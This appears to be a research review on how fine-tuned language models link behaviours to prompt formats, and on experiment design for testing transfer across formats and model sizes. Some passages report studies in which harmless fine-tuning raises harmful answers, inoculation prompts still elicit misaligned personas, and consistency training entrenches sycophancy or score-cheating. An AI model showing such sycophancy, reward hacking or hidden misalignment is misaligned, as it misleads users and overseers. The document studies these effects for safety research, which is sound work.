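Harmless training data can also create hidden links between format and behaviour. Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it on several datasets, such as one for mathematics, one for programming and one for refusing dangerous requests. Each dataset has accidental patterns of wording and layout. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase to describe a model linking a behaviour to these patterns instead of to the situations where the behaviour is appropriate.

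They studied Tülu 3, a version of Llama-3.1 whose developers have released all its training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses are in one programming dataset. The finished model sometimes answers a question about language with code if the question uses formal words like this.

Formatting had similar effects. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the questions contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. Many answers in the first dataset use a Python algebra tool. Tülu 3 has no access to the tool, but adding LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions made it write code for the tool 50% more often and invent the results. Its accuracy also fell, although the questions were otherwise the same.

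Murray and colleagues also reformatted 1,500 logic problems to look like Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which usually have short answers. The model's answers became 70% shorter on average, often just one word, and accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, barely changed, so it is unlikely that the new layout simply made the problems harder.

In another case, about 250 examples taught Tülu 3 to reject questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model then also rejected true premises, denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of the false-premise examples, or adding questions of the same form with true premises, made this mistake less common, which confirmed that the false-premise examples had caused it.

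A larger model may not avoid the problem. The 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Tülu 3 share the same fine-tuning data, and Murray and colleagues found all three of the accidental links they compared at every size. The links were most consistently strong at 8B, but there was no clear trend with size. All three versions had full fine-tuning, so we can't infer from them how strongly an adapter would learn such links.

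The team with the clarifying-question adapter could easily create one. Suppose it writes its incomplete requests as plain sentences and takes complete ones from an existing JSON dataset. The adapter could fit the data by making the model ask a question whenever the request isn't in JSON, whether or not any details are missing. It would still score perfectly on held-out requests from the same two sources.

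Extra context can also weaken an accidental link. When Murray and colleagues added earlier exchanges before the question about an invention, Tülu 3 wrongly rejected true premises less often, even when those exchanges were rejections. A test that uses only the question can therefore show a side effect that wouldn't appear in a product with a long system prompt. Testing in ordinary chat can also miss a side effect that a coding product would trigger.

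### When failure to transfer is useful

If switching to JSON stops the team's model from asking about missing details, its customers lose a useful feature. If a harmful side effect disappears in the test format but not in the product, the test gives false reassurance. But if it disappears in the format customers use, the failure to transfer protects them.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found an early example of this protection. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can make a chat model more willing to help with dangerous requests. The team trained Llama-2-7B-chat on school mathematics with one prompt template, then tested it with the same template or a different one. The templates included a plain one with only the usual chat markers, a safety one that adds an instruction to be helpful but safe, and the Alpaca one, which adds a standard introduction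 to the task.

| Template in training | Template in use | Harmful answers | Correct in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Safety | 0.00% | 6.52% |
| Safety | Safety | 18.08% | 33.51% |
| Plain | Safety | 1.08% | 30.00% |
| Plain | Plain | 11.00% | 33.39% |
| Plain | Alpaca | 20.50% | 24.74% |

Leaving the safety instruction out of training and adding it only when the model was used cut harmful answers from 18.08% to 1.08% and kept 87% of the gain in mathematics. The same approach worked on Mistral 7B and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where harmful answers fell from 22.75% to 4.50%.

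A mismatch between templates doesn't protect a model by itself. Moving from the plain template to the Alpaca one nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers. The safety template changes the prompt's content as well as its layout, so its benefit probably depends on an instruction whose effect the mathematics training had not weakened. Lyu and colleagues found that replacing one safety instruction with another was much less effective if training had already included the first.

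Inoculation prompting is meant to protect users from a bad behaviour by tying it to a prompt they will never see, but similar prompts can also bring the behaviour out. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the trained models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training prompt. They also made the claim at a substantial rate even when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters.

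*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests a more selective version of the method on three kinds of harmful advice. Among six types of prompt that didn't request the unwanted behaviour, those with the same structure as the training prompt produced the most of it in all three cases.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) takes the idea further by linking the unwanted behaviour to a special token that no typed text can produce. Only someone who controls how the model runs can insert the token. This protects users only if the behaviour stays tied to the token. But in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, which also used a special token, replacing it with ordinary English synonyms often still led to misaligned answers, although the strength of the effect varied widely between seeds.

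## Does training on several formats free a behaviour from its format?

If every training example is a plain sentence, the adapter has no examples showing that JSON requests should get the same replies. One remedy is to train on several formats. Suppose the team writes each request as a plain sentence, as JSON and as XML, and gives all three versions the same correct reply. The format then no longer helps to predict the reply, as long as complete and incomplete requests both appear in every format.

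Most experiments on this idea use templates, which are fixed wordings and layouts with slots for each question's content. The experiments mostly measure whether the answers are correct, and only some use LoRA.

### Arranging the examples

Training computes each update from a batch, a small group of examples. With 1,000 requests and three templates, the team has 3,000 examples, which it can arrange into batches in several ways. It can shuffle them all, so that each batch mixes requests and templates at random. It can use one template per batch and switch templates between batches. Or it can put all three versions of a request in the same batch, which leaves room for fewer distinct requests.

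With all the versions in one batch, the team can also add a penalty for disagreement between them. A method called PPCL runs the model on each of the $k$ versions of a request and records its probabilities for the next token at each position in the correct reply. It averages these over the reply to get one distribution $\bar p_l$ for each version $l$, then compares every pair of versions. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, writes the penalty in a form equivalent to

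$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{l<l'}\mathrm{JS}(\bar p_l,\bar p_{l'})$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average $m$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) from the random-number experiments:

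$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

If the model can only ask or guess, and it asks with probability 90% after a plain sentence and 30% after JSON, the divergence is about 0.21. The divergence is zero if both probabilities are 90%, but also if both are 10%. The penalty depends only on whether the probabilities match, so only the ordinary loss pushes the model towards asking.

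### The September 2026 comparison

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared these strategies on four pretrained-only checkpoints. They also tested CoIN, which trains the model to produce similar internal activations for different versions of one example and dissimilar activations for different examples. They trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others with different kinds of task, using human-written templates from PromptSource, a public collection. They fully fine-tuned the two small models and used rank-16 LoRA adapters on the two 8B models.

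The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the right order. Each cell gives the average over all templates, followed by the scores with the worst and best templates.

| Training | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | Qwen3-8B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 47.9 (21.0–62.9) | 51.4 (30.8–61.8) | 63.9 (51.9–73.0) | 63.4 (41.6–75.3) |
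| Several, shuffled | 53.1 (31.0–62.3) | 55.4 (40.6–63.2) | 64.2 (45.8–72.1) | 66.8 (48.5–77.0) |
| Several, one per batch | 53.4 (36.3–63.4) | 56.3 (44.9–64.8) | 64.5 (49.3–72.3) | 65.3 (46.2–76.0) |
| All versions in one batch | 52.4 (37.9–60.8) | 55.6 (45.2–62.7) | 64.8 (46.4–72.6) | 65.5 (46.7–75.8) |
| PPCL | 53.1 (31.6–63.9) | 52.1 (36.8–60.5) | 64.9 (47.0–74.1) | 65.9 (48.0–75.1) |
| CoIN | 51.1 (30.2–61.3) | 52.9 (39.2–60.7) | 64.3 (53.0–72.0) | 67.3 (48.0–77.4) |

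Training on several templates clearly helped the small models, especially on the worst template. Longer training doesn't explain this. When Sadrieh and Štefánik gave the one-template models five passes through the data, to match the number of updates, the worst-template score on Llama-3.2-1B rose only to 24.2, compared with 36.3 for training on several templates, one per batch.

The LoRA results are mixed. On Qwen3-8B, every method raised the worst-template score by at least 4.6 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average score rose by at most one point, and every multi-template method except CoIN lowered the worst-template score. Since only the larger models had adapters, the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of model size. The two adapters may also have differed, since in Sadrieh's thesis, which uses the same four models, the Llama adapter covered the output layer and the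 Qwen adapter did not.

A large gap between templates remained in every case, which Sadrieh and Štefánik put at 40–57% of performance. Judging by the table, the top of that range comes from training on one template, while the multi-template methods leave a gap of 40–47% when averaged over the four models.

The paper recommends either shuffling or using one template per batch, and argues that putting all the versions of an example together makes them interfere. When the versions were trained together, at least two templates pushed 57–64% of the trainable weights in opposite directions. Different questions under a single template might conflict just as often, but the paper doesn't make that comparison. Training the versions together also gave the best worst-template score on both small models, so the conflict can't have done much harm there.

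The penalty's benefit did not carry over reliably to new tasks. On Llama-3.2-1B, PPCL cut the divergence between templates to 0.024 on new examples of the training tasks, from 0.109 with one-template training. On unseen tasks, however, its divergence was 0.088, higher than the one-template model's 0.070. With LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, PPCL had lower divergence on unseen tasks than one-template training (0.062 against 0.085), but simply putting all the versions in one batch did slightly better, at 0.058.

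### More templates or better ones?

Sadrieh's October 2026 thesis examines how many templates are enough. He trained the two small models, without LoRA, on one, two, three, and an average of about 5.3 or 6.3 templates per dataset. Scores with the average and worst templates generally rose with the number of templates, and answers to the same question varied less. The first few added templates helped most. Llama-3.2-1B, however, did better with two templates than with three, probably because the third was a poor one.

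No single template matched training on all of them, even when Sadrieh chose the best one for each dataset after seeing the results. Choosing a template this way helped Qwen3-0.6B a little and made Llama-3.2-1B worse. The two models had the same best template on about 30% of datasets and the same worst template on about 43%. Random picks would agree about 18% of the time, given the number of templates per dataset, so the agreement is above chance but too weak to choose a template on one model and rely on it for the other. Near-ties between templates could make the agreement look lower than it is.

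An older result supports this. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only separators, spacing, capitals and list numbering, without training any model. On one task, Llama-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 points between equivalent formats. When one format beat another on Llama-2-7B, it also beat it on Llama-2-13B 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the order held only 61% of the time. These models are now old, but which formats work well still seems to vary between small modern models.

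One reason may be that a template is rarely good or bad for every question. Sadrieh measured the gap between the best and worst template on each question and averaged these gaps. The gap between the templates' overall scores was only about 46% as large as that average, because different templates failed on different questions.

Sadrieh therefore tried to reduce the conflict between templates. His method computes a separate update for each template, takes a vote on the direction for every weight, and averages only the updates that match the winning direction. This roughly halved the variation in answers to individual questions on the two fully fine-tuned models, but the advantage disappeared on the 8B models with LoRA. Sadrieh suggests that LoRA updates don't share a common set of coordinates, so voting on each number separately makes less sense. A method that makes a fully fine-tuned model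 more robust may not do the same for an adapter.

The thesis also favours shuffling over one template per batch, while the September paper recommends both schedules and reports that one template per batch gives the most reliable gains on the worst template. The two projects share a first author and used the same four models, but their sets of training templates differed slightly. The ranking of the schedules is evidently less certain than the benefit of using several templates.

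### Training across answer types

The templates above mostly change how a question reads. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also changed the type of answer. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false statements, sentences with a blank, and open questions, with three wordings of each. They counted a question as solved in a given format if the model answered at least two of the three wordings correctly.

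They fully fine-tuned GLM4 models, without LoRA, and tested them on new questions in the same four formats.

| Model and training | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B, untrained | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| GLM4-9B, more multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| GLM4-9B, 30% of questions in all formats | 90.4% | 17.0% |
| GLM4-9B, every question in all formats | 92.2% | 19.6% |
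| GLM4-32B, untrained | 89.9% | 26.0% |
| GLM4-32B, every question in all formats | 93.3% | 31.1% |

The multiple-choice control has as many training examples as the 30% mixture, so the improvement must come from the variety of formats rather than the extra examples. Rewriting a random 30% of the questions gave about two thirds of the full improvement on the stricter measure. Training mattered less than size, since the untrained 32B model solved more questions in all four formats than the fully trained 9B model.

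Of the questions the 32B model could solve in at least one format after training, it solved only a third in all formats. Some of this gap reflects guessing and real differences in difficulty, rather than format alone. A model that guessed independently at random on true-or-false and four-option questions, and got everything else wrong, would "solve" about 58% of questions in at least one format. Recalling an answer is also harder than recognising it in a list. The 31.1% is therefore the more informative figure.

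### Held-out formats and a majority vote

All four of those answer types appeared in training, so the results don't show what happens with a new one. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) held some formats out of training, and used LoRA on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

Their method needs no labelled answers. The model answers each question under every template, and an answer it gives under more than half of them becomes the training target for all of them. If no answer has a majority, the method skips the question. A further penalty pulls minority and less confident predictions towards the most confident predictions in the majority. Across 11 classification datasets, this raised agreement between templates on the Qwen model by 11.6 points and the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) by 8.9.

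Hejabi and colleagues trained the Qwen model on 5 or 10 of the 15 templates for each of three datasets about logical implication, and tested it on the same 5 held-out templates. On a similar dataset with 10 templates, they trained on 5 and tested on the other 5. Agreement and F1 on the unseen templates improved over the untrained model. More training templates usually helped, although results on one dataset got slightly worse between 5 and 10 training templates. The last point on each curve doesn't show performance on unseen templates, because that model was trained on every template, including those in the test.

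This is direct evidence that an adapter can become more consistent on templates it was not trained on. However, the unseen templates come from the same PromptSource collection as the training templates, and the model only had to choose between a few fixed labels.

Voting can also make a model more consistently wrong. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement on the Qwen model rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. The untrained model was poor at this task, so its majority answers were an unreliable guide.

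### Can consistency entrench a bad behaviour?

A wrong label in a language test does little harm, but the same process could make a harmful habit more stable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in 602 runs on models with 7B to 70B parameters. They used LoRA to give each model one of four faults, then applied one of seven consistency methods, most of which train the model on its own selected or revised answers. They compared how often the fault appeared before and after this second round of training.

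| Fault | Runs in which the fault became less common |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Cheating to get a high score | 63% |
| Reliance on a misleading clue | 50% |
| Sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong arithmetic) | 25% |

These percentages count decreases of any size, so they show the usual direction of the effect but not its strength. The strongest effects came from a method that trains the model to produce the same internal activations whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue. This method cut score-cheating by 55 points and emergent misalignment by 17, but raised sycophancy by 19.

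Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that are already stable and weakens erratic ones. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while the cheating took many forms. In a control experiment, however, training models on a single answer of their own to each prompt, with no selection or comparison, also reduced cheating in 70% of runs. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points in the control, but rose by 7.8 points under a method in which the model revises its own answers. The reduction in cheating may instead come from any training on the model's own answers, and the increase in sycophancy from the steps that select or revise them.

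The starting model also mattered. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the pretrained-only Llama-3.1 models and left it almost unchanged in the instruct versions. Starting from an instruct model may therefore reduce the risk of this particular fault.

Only one of the seven methods compares answers across formats. It collects an ordinary answer, a step-by-step answer and a JSON answer, and keeps the example if the ordinary answer agrees with at least one of the other two. It reduced emergent misalignment in 76% of runs but, like the other six methods, increased sycophancy more often than not. The experiment did not test whether a fault confined to one format spreads to the others.

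Hejabi and colleagues' voting rule suggests that training on several formats could spread either harmless or harmful behaviour across them. If a model gives harmful answers in one format out of five, training on the majority answer would teach it to give the harmless answer in all five. If it gives harmful answers in three of the five, the same rule would teach it to give them in the other two. When the team supplies the correct replies itself, a vote can't pick the wrong answer, but a flaw in those replies would appear in every format.

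### How new were the new formats?

The number of formats in these experiments is small, and the test formats were seldom very different from the training ones.

| Experiment | Formats in training | Formats in the test | LoRA | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadrieh and Štefánik | Up to 12 templates per dataset | 5–15 templates per dataset, on new tasks | 8B models only | Overlap with the correct answer |
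| Sadrieh, number of templates | 1 to about 6 per dataset | Templates for new tasks | No | Overlap with the correct answer |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 answer types | The same 4 | No | Correct answers |
| Hejabi and colleagues | 5 or 10 templates | 5 unseen templates | Yes | Correct labels and agreement |
| Africa and Mani, format method | 3 answer formats | Standard tests for each fault | Yes | Bad behaviour |

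The PromptSource templates are mostly ordinary English. For a dataset about the causes of everyday events, one template is worded as a request for the "most plausible cause" and another as a request for help choosing the more likely option. They differ in wording and in where the two options appear. A model could handle all of these templates and still fail when the whole request is a JSON object inside a tool-use scaffold.

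Apart from Africa and Mani's work, the evidence concerns accuracy. Their experiment measures behaviour, but it gives no results for a format that was absent from training. The clarifying-question adapter would need evidence about behaviour in such a format. Adding JSON and XML versions of its training requests would take little work and would probably help with those two layouts, but a customer who sends requests in another layout would still be relying on an untested format.

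## What experiment would establish transfer?

The clarifying-question team can run one experiment, testing every model in every format, to find out whether its adapter will work in a layout it has never tried and whether the same recipe would work at 70B. Training on more formats doesn't answer either question.

### Crossing size with format

The team could train adapters on Llama models of 3B, 8B and 70B, and check any pattern it finds on Qwen3 models of 8B and 32B. All the training prompts would be plain sentences. The team would then test each model on the same new requests, some complete and some with a detail missing, written as plain sentences, in JSON, in XML and in a tool-use scaffold. By comparing every combination of size and format, it could see whether changing the format weakens the trained behaviour more at one size than at another.

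Each model needs testing without an adapter in every format, because baseline success rates can differ greatly between formats. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), a pretrained-only 35B Qwen3.5 checkpoint completed 4.3% of tasks when tool interactions were in JSON and 33.0% when they combined Markdown with XML. A 33% success rate after training would be a gain of almost 29 points in JSON but no gain in Markdown with XML.

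Each model also needs a control adapter, trained on matched data without the behaviour, to measure what fine-tuning does in general. Domingues and colleagues trained their controls on the same prompts as their harmful adapters, but with harmless answers. That design would work badly here because the control would learn to answer incomplete requests with guesses, which is the opposite of asking, and this would exaggerate the behaviour adapter's effect. A fairer control would use complete requests with direct answers of similar length. Even this might make the model slightly less likely to ask, so the team should report both comparisons.

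The team should tune the learning rate separately at each model size, because differences caused by a shared rate can look like effects of size. It should choose the rate using requests written in plain sentences that appear in neither the training data nor the final test. If it picks the rate that works best in JSON, JSON no longer counts as an unseen format.

With five seeds, the five models need 50 training runs, half of them for controls, plus the learning-rate searches. If the compute per run is proportional to model size, the 70B model uses more than half of the total.

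### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. They show how often a small and a large model ask for the missing detail when a request is incomplete.

| Model and format | Without adapter | With adapter | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, training format | 10% | 70% | 60 points |
| Small, new format | 12% | 50% | 38 points |
| Large, training format | 15% | 80% | 65 points |
| Large, new format | 14% | 75% | 61 points |

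In the new format, the small model keeps 38 of its 60 points of lift (63%), and the large model keeps 61 of its 65 (94%). The small model therefore loses 22 points and the large one loses 4.

The adapter clearly works in the new format at both sizes, but it seems to depend more on format in the small model, by 18 points. If each rate comes from 200 separate answers, chance variation in the answers alone makes that difference uncertain by about 15.5 points either way. So the difference is probably real for these two adapters, but it could be as small as 2.5 points.

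The gap between the two models doesn't seem to be explained by the large model's rates being nearer 100%, where changes can look smaller. On a log-odds scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the two models keep 65% and 93% of their lift, almost the same as before.

The table doesn't show that size caused the difference. A single unlucky training run on the small model, or a learning rate poorly suited to it, could produce the same figures. The pattern might also reverse in another new format. Even if it held, it would not predict the result for a model larger than both.

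### Above the baseline, or as strong as before?

In the new format, the small model asks 50% of the time with its adapter and 12% without. The increase is significant by any reasonable test and would meet the criterion Ye and colleagues used for their 6,575 datasets. But with the adapter, the model asks 20 percentage points less often than in the training format. Baldelli and colleagues saw the same pattern in JSON with one of their Qwen3-1.7B adapters.

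The opposite mistake is to treat a difference that isn't significant as proof that nothing changed. A researcher who does this is more likely to conclude that transfer was perfect when the test is small. With 200 answers per rate, the large model's fall from 80% to 75% is not significant. With 20 answers, even the small model's fall from 70% to 50% wouldn't be.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original. None specified in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

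An equivalence test starts with that number, called the margin. The usual procedure, TOST (two one-sided tests), checks whether the data rule out both a loss and a gain as large as the margin. At the 5% level, a result passes both tests if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The large model lost 4 points of lift, with a 90% interval from a gain of 5 to a loss of 13. This result fails even with a margin of 10 points, although 94% of the lift appears to have survived.

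The margin should depend on how large a loss would matter in use. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the gaps of interest were 30 to 48 points. A researcher who instead calculates the margin from the results can conclude only that effects larger than the margin are unlikely, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) notes.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares puzzle-solving in English and Korean, found significant differences for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and the margin was 10.

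### How many answers?

Suppose two rates are both near $p$, and each comes from $n$ answers to different requests. The 95% interval for their difference extends either way by about

$$h = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a rate of 70%, 200 answers per cell (one model in one format) give an uncertainty of about 9 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 645 answers per cell. Comparing two lifts involves four rates, so the uncertainty rises to about 11 points for either model in the example. Ten answers to each of 20 requests would provide less information than one answer to each of 200 requests, because answers to the same request tend to agree.

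Passing an equivalence test takes more data still. With a margin $m$ and no true difference, the required number is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + z)\,s}{m}\right)^2$$

If the two formats use different requests, $s^2 = 2p(1-p)$. If they use the same requests, $s^2$ is the share of requests on which the two results differ. Singh sets $z$ at 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing. That actually gives only a 60% chance, because the estimate can miss on either side, and 80% needs a $z$ of 1.28. At a rate of 70% and a margin of 5 points, the team would need about 1,440 answers in each format. If it used the same requests in both and the results differed on 20% of them, about 685 would be enough. (The value 0.84 is right for a team that tests only for a loss.)

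Using the same requests also reveals changes that don't show up in the totals. Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 mathematics questions. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, but 17.7% of the individual results changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A model with an adapter could likewise ask equally often in plain text and JSON, but about different requests.

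### Why more answers cannot replace more training runs

The answers from one adapter show how that adapter behaves, however many the team collects. They can't show how much the result would change if the team trained it again. With $k$ training runs and $n$ answers from each, the variance of the average rate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{kn}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs. More answers reduce only the second term.

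Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points between their three runs. If the team's adapters varied as much, one run at each of two sizes would leave the difference between the sizes uncertain by about 12 points, even with unlimited answers. Five runs at each size would reduce that uncertainty to about 5.5 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would have needed about 11 runs of each version to reliably detect their largest effect, 6.3 points.

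Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. The 95% interval for that 4.4 is 2.3 to 27.7. The variation also depends on what the experimenter measures. The same three models all reasoned in Greek, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. The variation can change with the training data too. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), detecting a given difference between accent or ethnic groups in speech models could take several runs in one setting and only one in another. The team should therefore measure the variation in the behaviour it is studying, preferably at each model size. It should also report every run, because the best one shows only how lucky a run can be. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about coding agents.

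Comparing formats may need fewer training runs than comparing sizes, because the team tests the same adapter in both formats. A weak training run will often lower both rates, which partly cancels its effect on the difference between them. The team needs repeated training runs to make a claim about the recipe, but not to decide whether one finished adapter is fit to ship.

### Scoring errors

A lenient scorer can credit a model with a behaviour it doesn't have. Santillana (2026), in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, compared two small Spanish-language models for computer security, with about 0.6B and 1.1B parameters. They scored 0.660 and 0.650 on an automatic test of tool use that gave credit for naming the right tool anywhere in the answer. On a stricter check that required a well-formed call, the smaller model succeeded on all six examples and the larger one on none. Six examples would be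 too few to measure a modest difference, but they were enough to detect one this large.

A scorer can also be too strict. An earlier version of Santillana's test left out the tool descriptions and deleted special tokens before scoring, so it would have marked a perfect tool call as missing. A retrained model scored 0 out of 8, a result Santillana later discarded. The choice of scorer can affect results more than the treatment does. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer, one model's mathematics accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs.

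The same kinds of error could affect the clarifying-question test. A scorer that looks for question marks would count "Shall I go ahead?" and miss "Please tell me how many people are coming." A strict JSON parser could produce the small model's result in the worked example. If that model still asked 70% of the time, but the parser rejected two in every seven of its questions as malformed JSON, the measured rate would be 50%.

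Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, measured formatting errors of this kind separately. They rewrote tool definitions in up to 32 equivalent ways and rejected any call that broke the current version's rules. They then repeated the test but carried out invalid calls whose intended action was clear. The increase in success shows how much of the original failure came from syntax. With one way of splitting up tools, syntax errors accounted for almost all of Llama-3.1-8B's loss, while the newer Qwen3.5 models made almost no such errors in any version.

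The team could also score each answer both strictly and leniently. The strict rate measures how often a customer's software will receive a usable question, and the lenient rate shows whether the adapter's behaviour survived. Answers that neither scorer can read should have their own category, as in *The Fellowship of the Query* (2026). *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* instead excludes a model from the results for any format it produces less than 90% of the time. That keeps formatting failures out of the comparison, but in a study of model size it would probably exclude the small models that fail most often.

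Formatting problems can also look like lost ability. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw a commonsense score fall by 3.0 points in all 12 of their fine-tuned models. When they asked the same questions with a more constrained answer format, the score rose by 1.7 points instead. Testing 12 models did not expose the error because it affected all of them.

### Lost ability and apparent safety

A model that can no longer answer properly may also stop giving harmful answers. A test that counts only harmful answers would then show an improvement in safety. Goedel-Prover-V2's high score on requests that needed no tool was misleading in the same way.

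A model that has lost the ability to answer questions can also be scored as less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on harmless data and asked the models 1,840 safety questions. After training on multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers, Qwen3-4B often gave a single letter in response to the safety questions too. Llama Guard, an automatic safety judge, rated many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. It rated 48.7% of responses as harmful for the most accurate adapter, compared with 27.0% before training. A judge that looked for usable harmful instructions might have rated the same model very safe, and neither rating would show that the model had stopped answering the questions.

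A single score can also hide a trade-off between safety and ability. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried SafeLoRA, a method that alters a finished adapter to preserve safety. On Llama-3.1-8B trained for mathematics, its safest version cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but it also cut accuracy from 68.5% to 49.7%, close to the 45.9% the model scored before the mathematics training.

Ability tests therefore belong alongside the main measure in every format. Nutter and colleagues' ability tests included tool calls in both JSON and XML. Domingues and colleagues flag any model that becomes more misaligned while losing more than 5 points of general ability. They also leave incoherent answers out of their misalignment rates. This is sensible, but the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 points on average, so its rates after training are based on a smaller and possibly unusual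 set of answers.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly. This could detect nonsense within one format, but it is probably unreliable for comparing formats, since JSON and ordinary prose may differ in perplexity even when both make sense.

### When the old habit gives the right answer

New test requests can still be too easy if the model can answer them correctly by following a habit from training. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Which Differences Matter?*, examined this by training LoRA adapters for a 2B Qwen3.5 model to apply arithmetic rules. They put any two rules that could produce the same decisions on the same side of the split between training and test, so no test rule was just a training rule written differently.

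Accuracy on the new rules rose from 38.1% to 57.1%. The gain was 28.1 points for the rules whose answers agreed most with those of a training rule, and 11.5 points for the rules that agreed least. Lai and colleagues also picked out groups of four questions on which the closest training rule gave the wrong answer every time. The average gain on these groups was only 1.4 points, but this average is unrepresentative because accuracy fell 6.1 points with one set of training rules and rose 8.9 with another. The two sets had only 39 and 32 such groups, so the exact figures are uncertain.

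Complete requests are the hard cases for the clarifying-question adapter, because a model that always asks a question will fail on them. The team should report results separately for complete and incomplete requests, and for each format, because an average over JSON and XML could hide a gain in one and a failure in the other.

### Training on five templates and testing on a sixth

To find out whether training on several formats helps with a new one, the team could write each request in six templates: a plain sentence, a polite question, a Markdown list, JSON, XML and a tool call. It would train an adapter on five of them and test it on the sixth with new requests, then repeat this until each template has been left out once. For XML, the team could compare the adapter trained without it to the five trained with it, on the same requests and after the same amount of training.

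*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) used a smaller version of this design for a model that explains software verification results. It trained on three of four templates at a time, rotating which one was held out. Explanations were sound 82.4% of the time with unseen templates and 90.0% with familiar ones, and the drop ranged from 3 to 11 points across the categories the paper describes.

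A single unseen template may be too similar to those used in training. Training on JSON could help with XML but not with a less familiar layout. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with LoRA on seven versions of its tool definitions, the gains carried over to new combinations of the same changes and to closely related changes, but not to new kinds of change. The experiment should also include a harder test that leaves JSON, XML and tool calls all out of training.

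The templates need checking, because one that leaves out information needed for the answer makes every model seem sensitive to format. Sadrieh removed templates that turned an example into a different task or that nobody could answer without further context. In one of these, the model had to say what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for, and the expected answer was "other location", a category name that was not in the prompt.

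Sadrieh and Štefánik report the average, best and worst results across templates for each dataset, which is more informative than an average alone. But chance widens the gap between best and worst. If a model's true rate were 70% with all six templates, a sample of 200 answers per template would typically produce a gap of about 8 points.

The full rotation needs six times as many training runs as a single split. A team with a limited budget could run it at 8B, then repeat only the hardest splits at 70B.

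### What each claim needs

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| This adapter works in a new format | The same adapter in that format, compared with the untuned model in the same format; complete and incomplete requests; a hand-checked scorer |
| The behaviour is as strong as in the training format | All of the above, plus a margin set in advance and an interval for the loss of lift that lies within it |
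| The recipe works at a larger size | New adapters at that size with several seeds and a tuned learning rate; an untuned model and a matched control |
| Larger models depend less on format | Every size in every format, with several seeds per size; a test of the difference in lost lift; a second model family |
| Training on several formats helps with new ones | Rotated unseen templates, plus a whole kind of format left out of training |
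| A harmful side effect is absent | A margin for the largest acceptable rise; prompts that resemble the training data; ability and coherence tests in each format |
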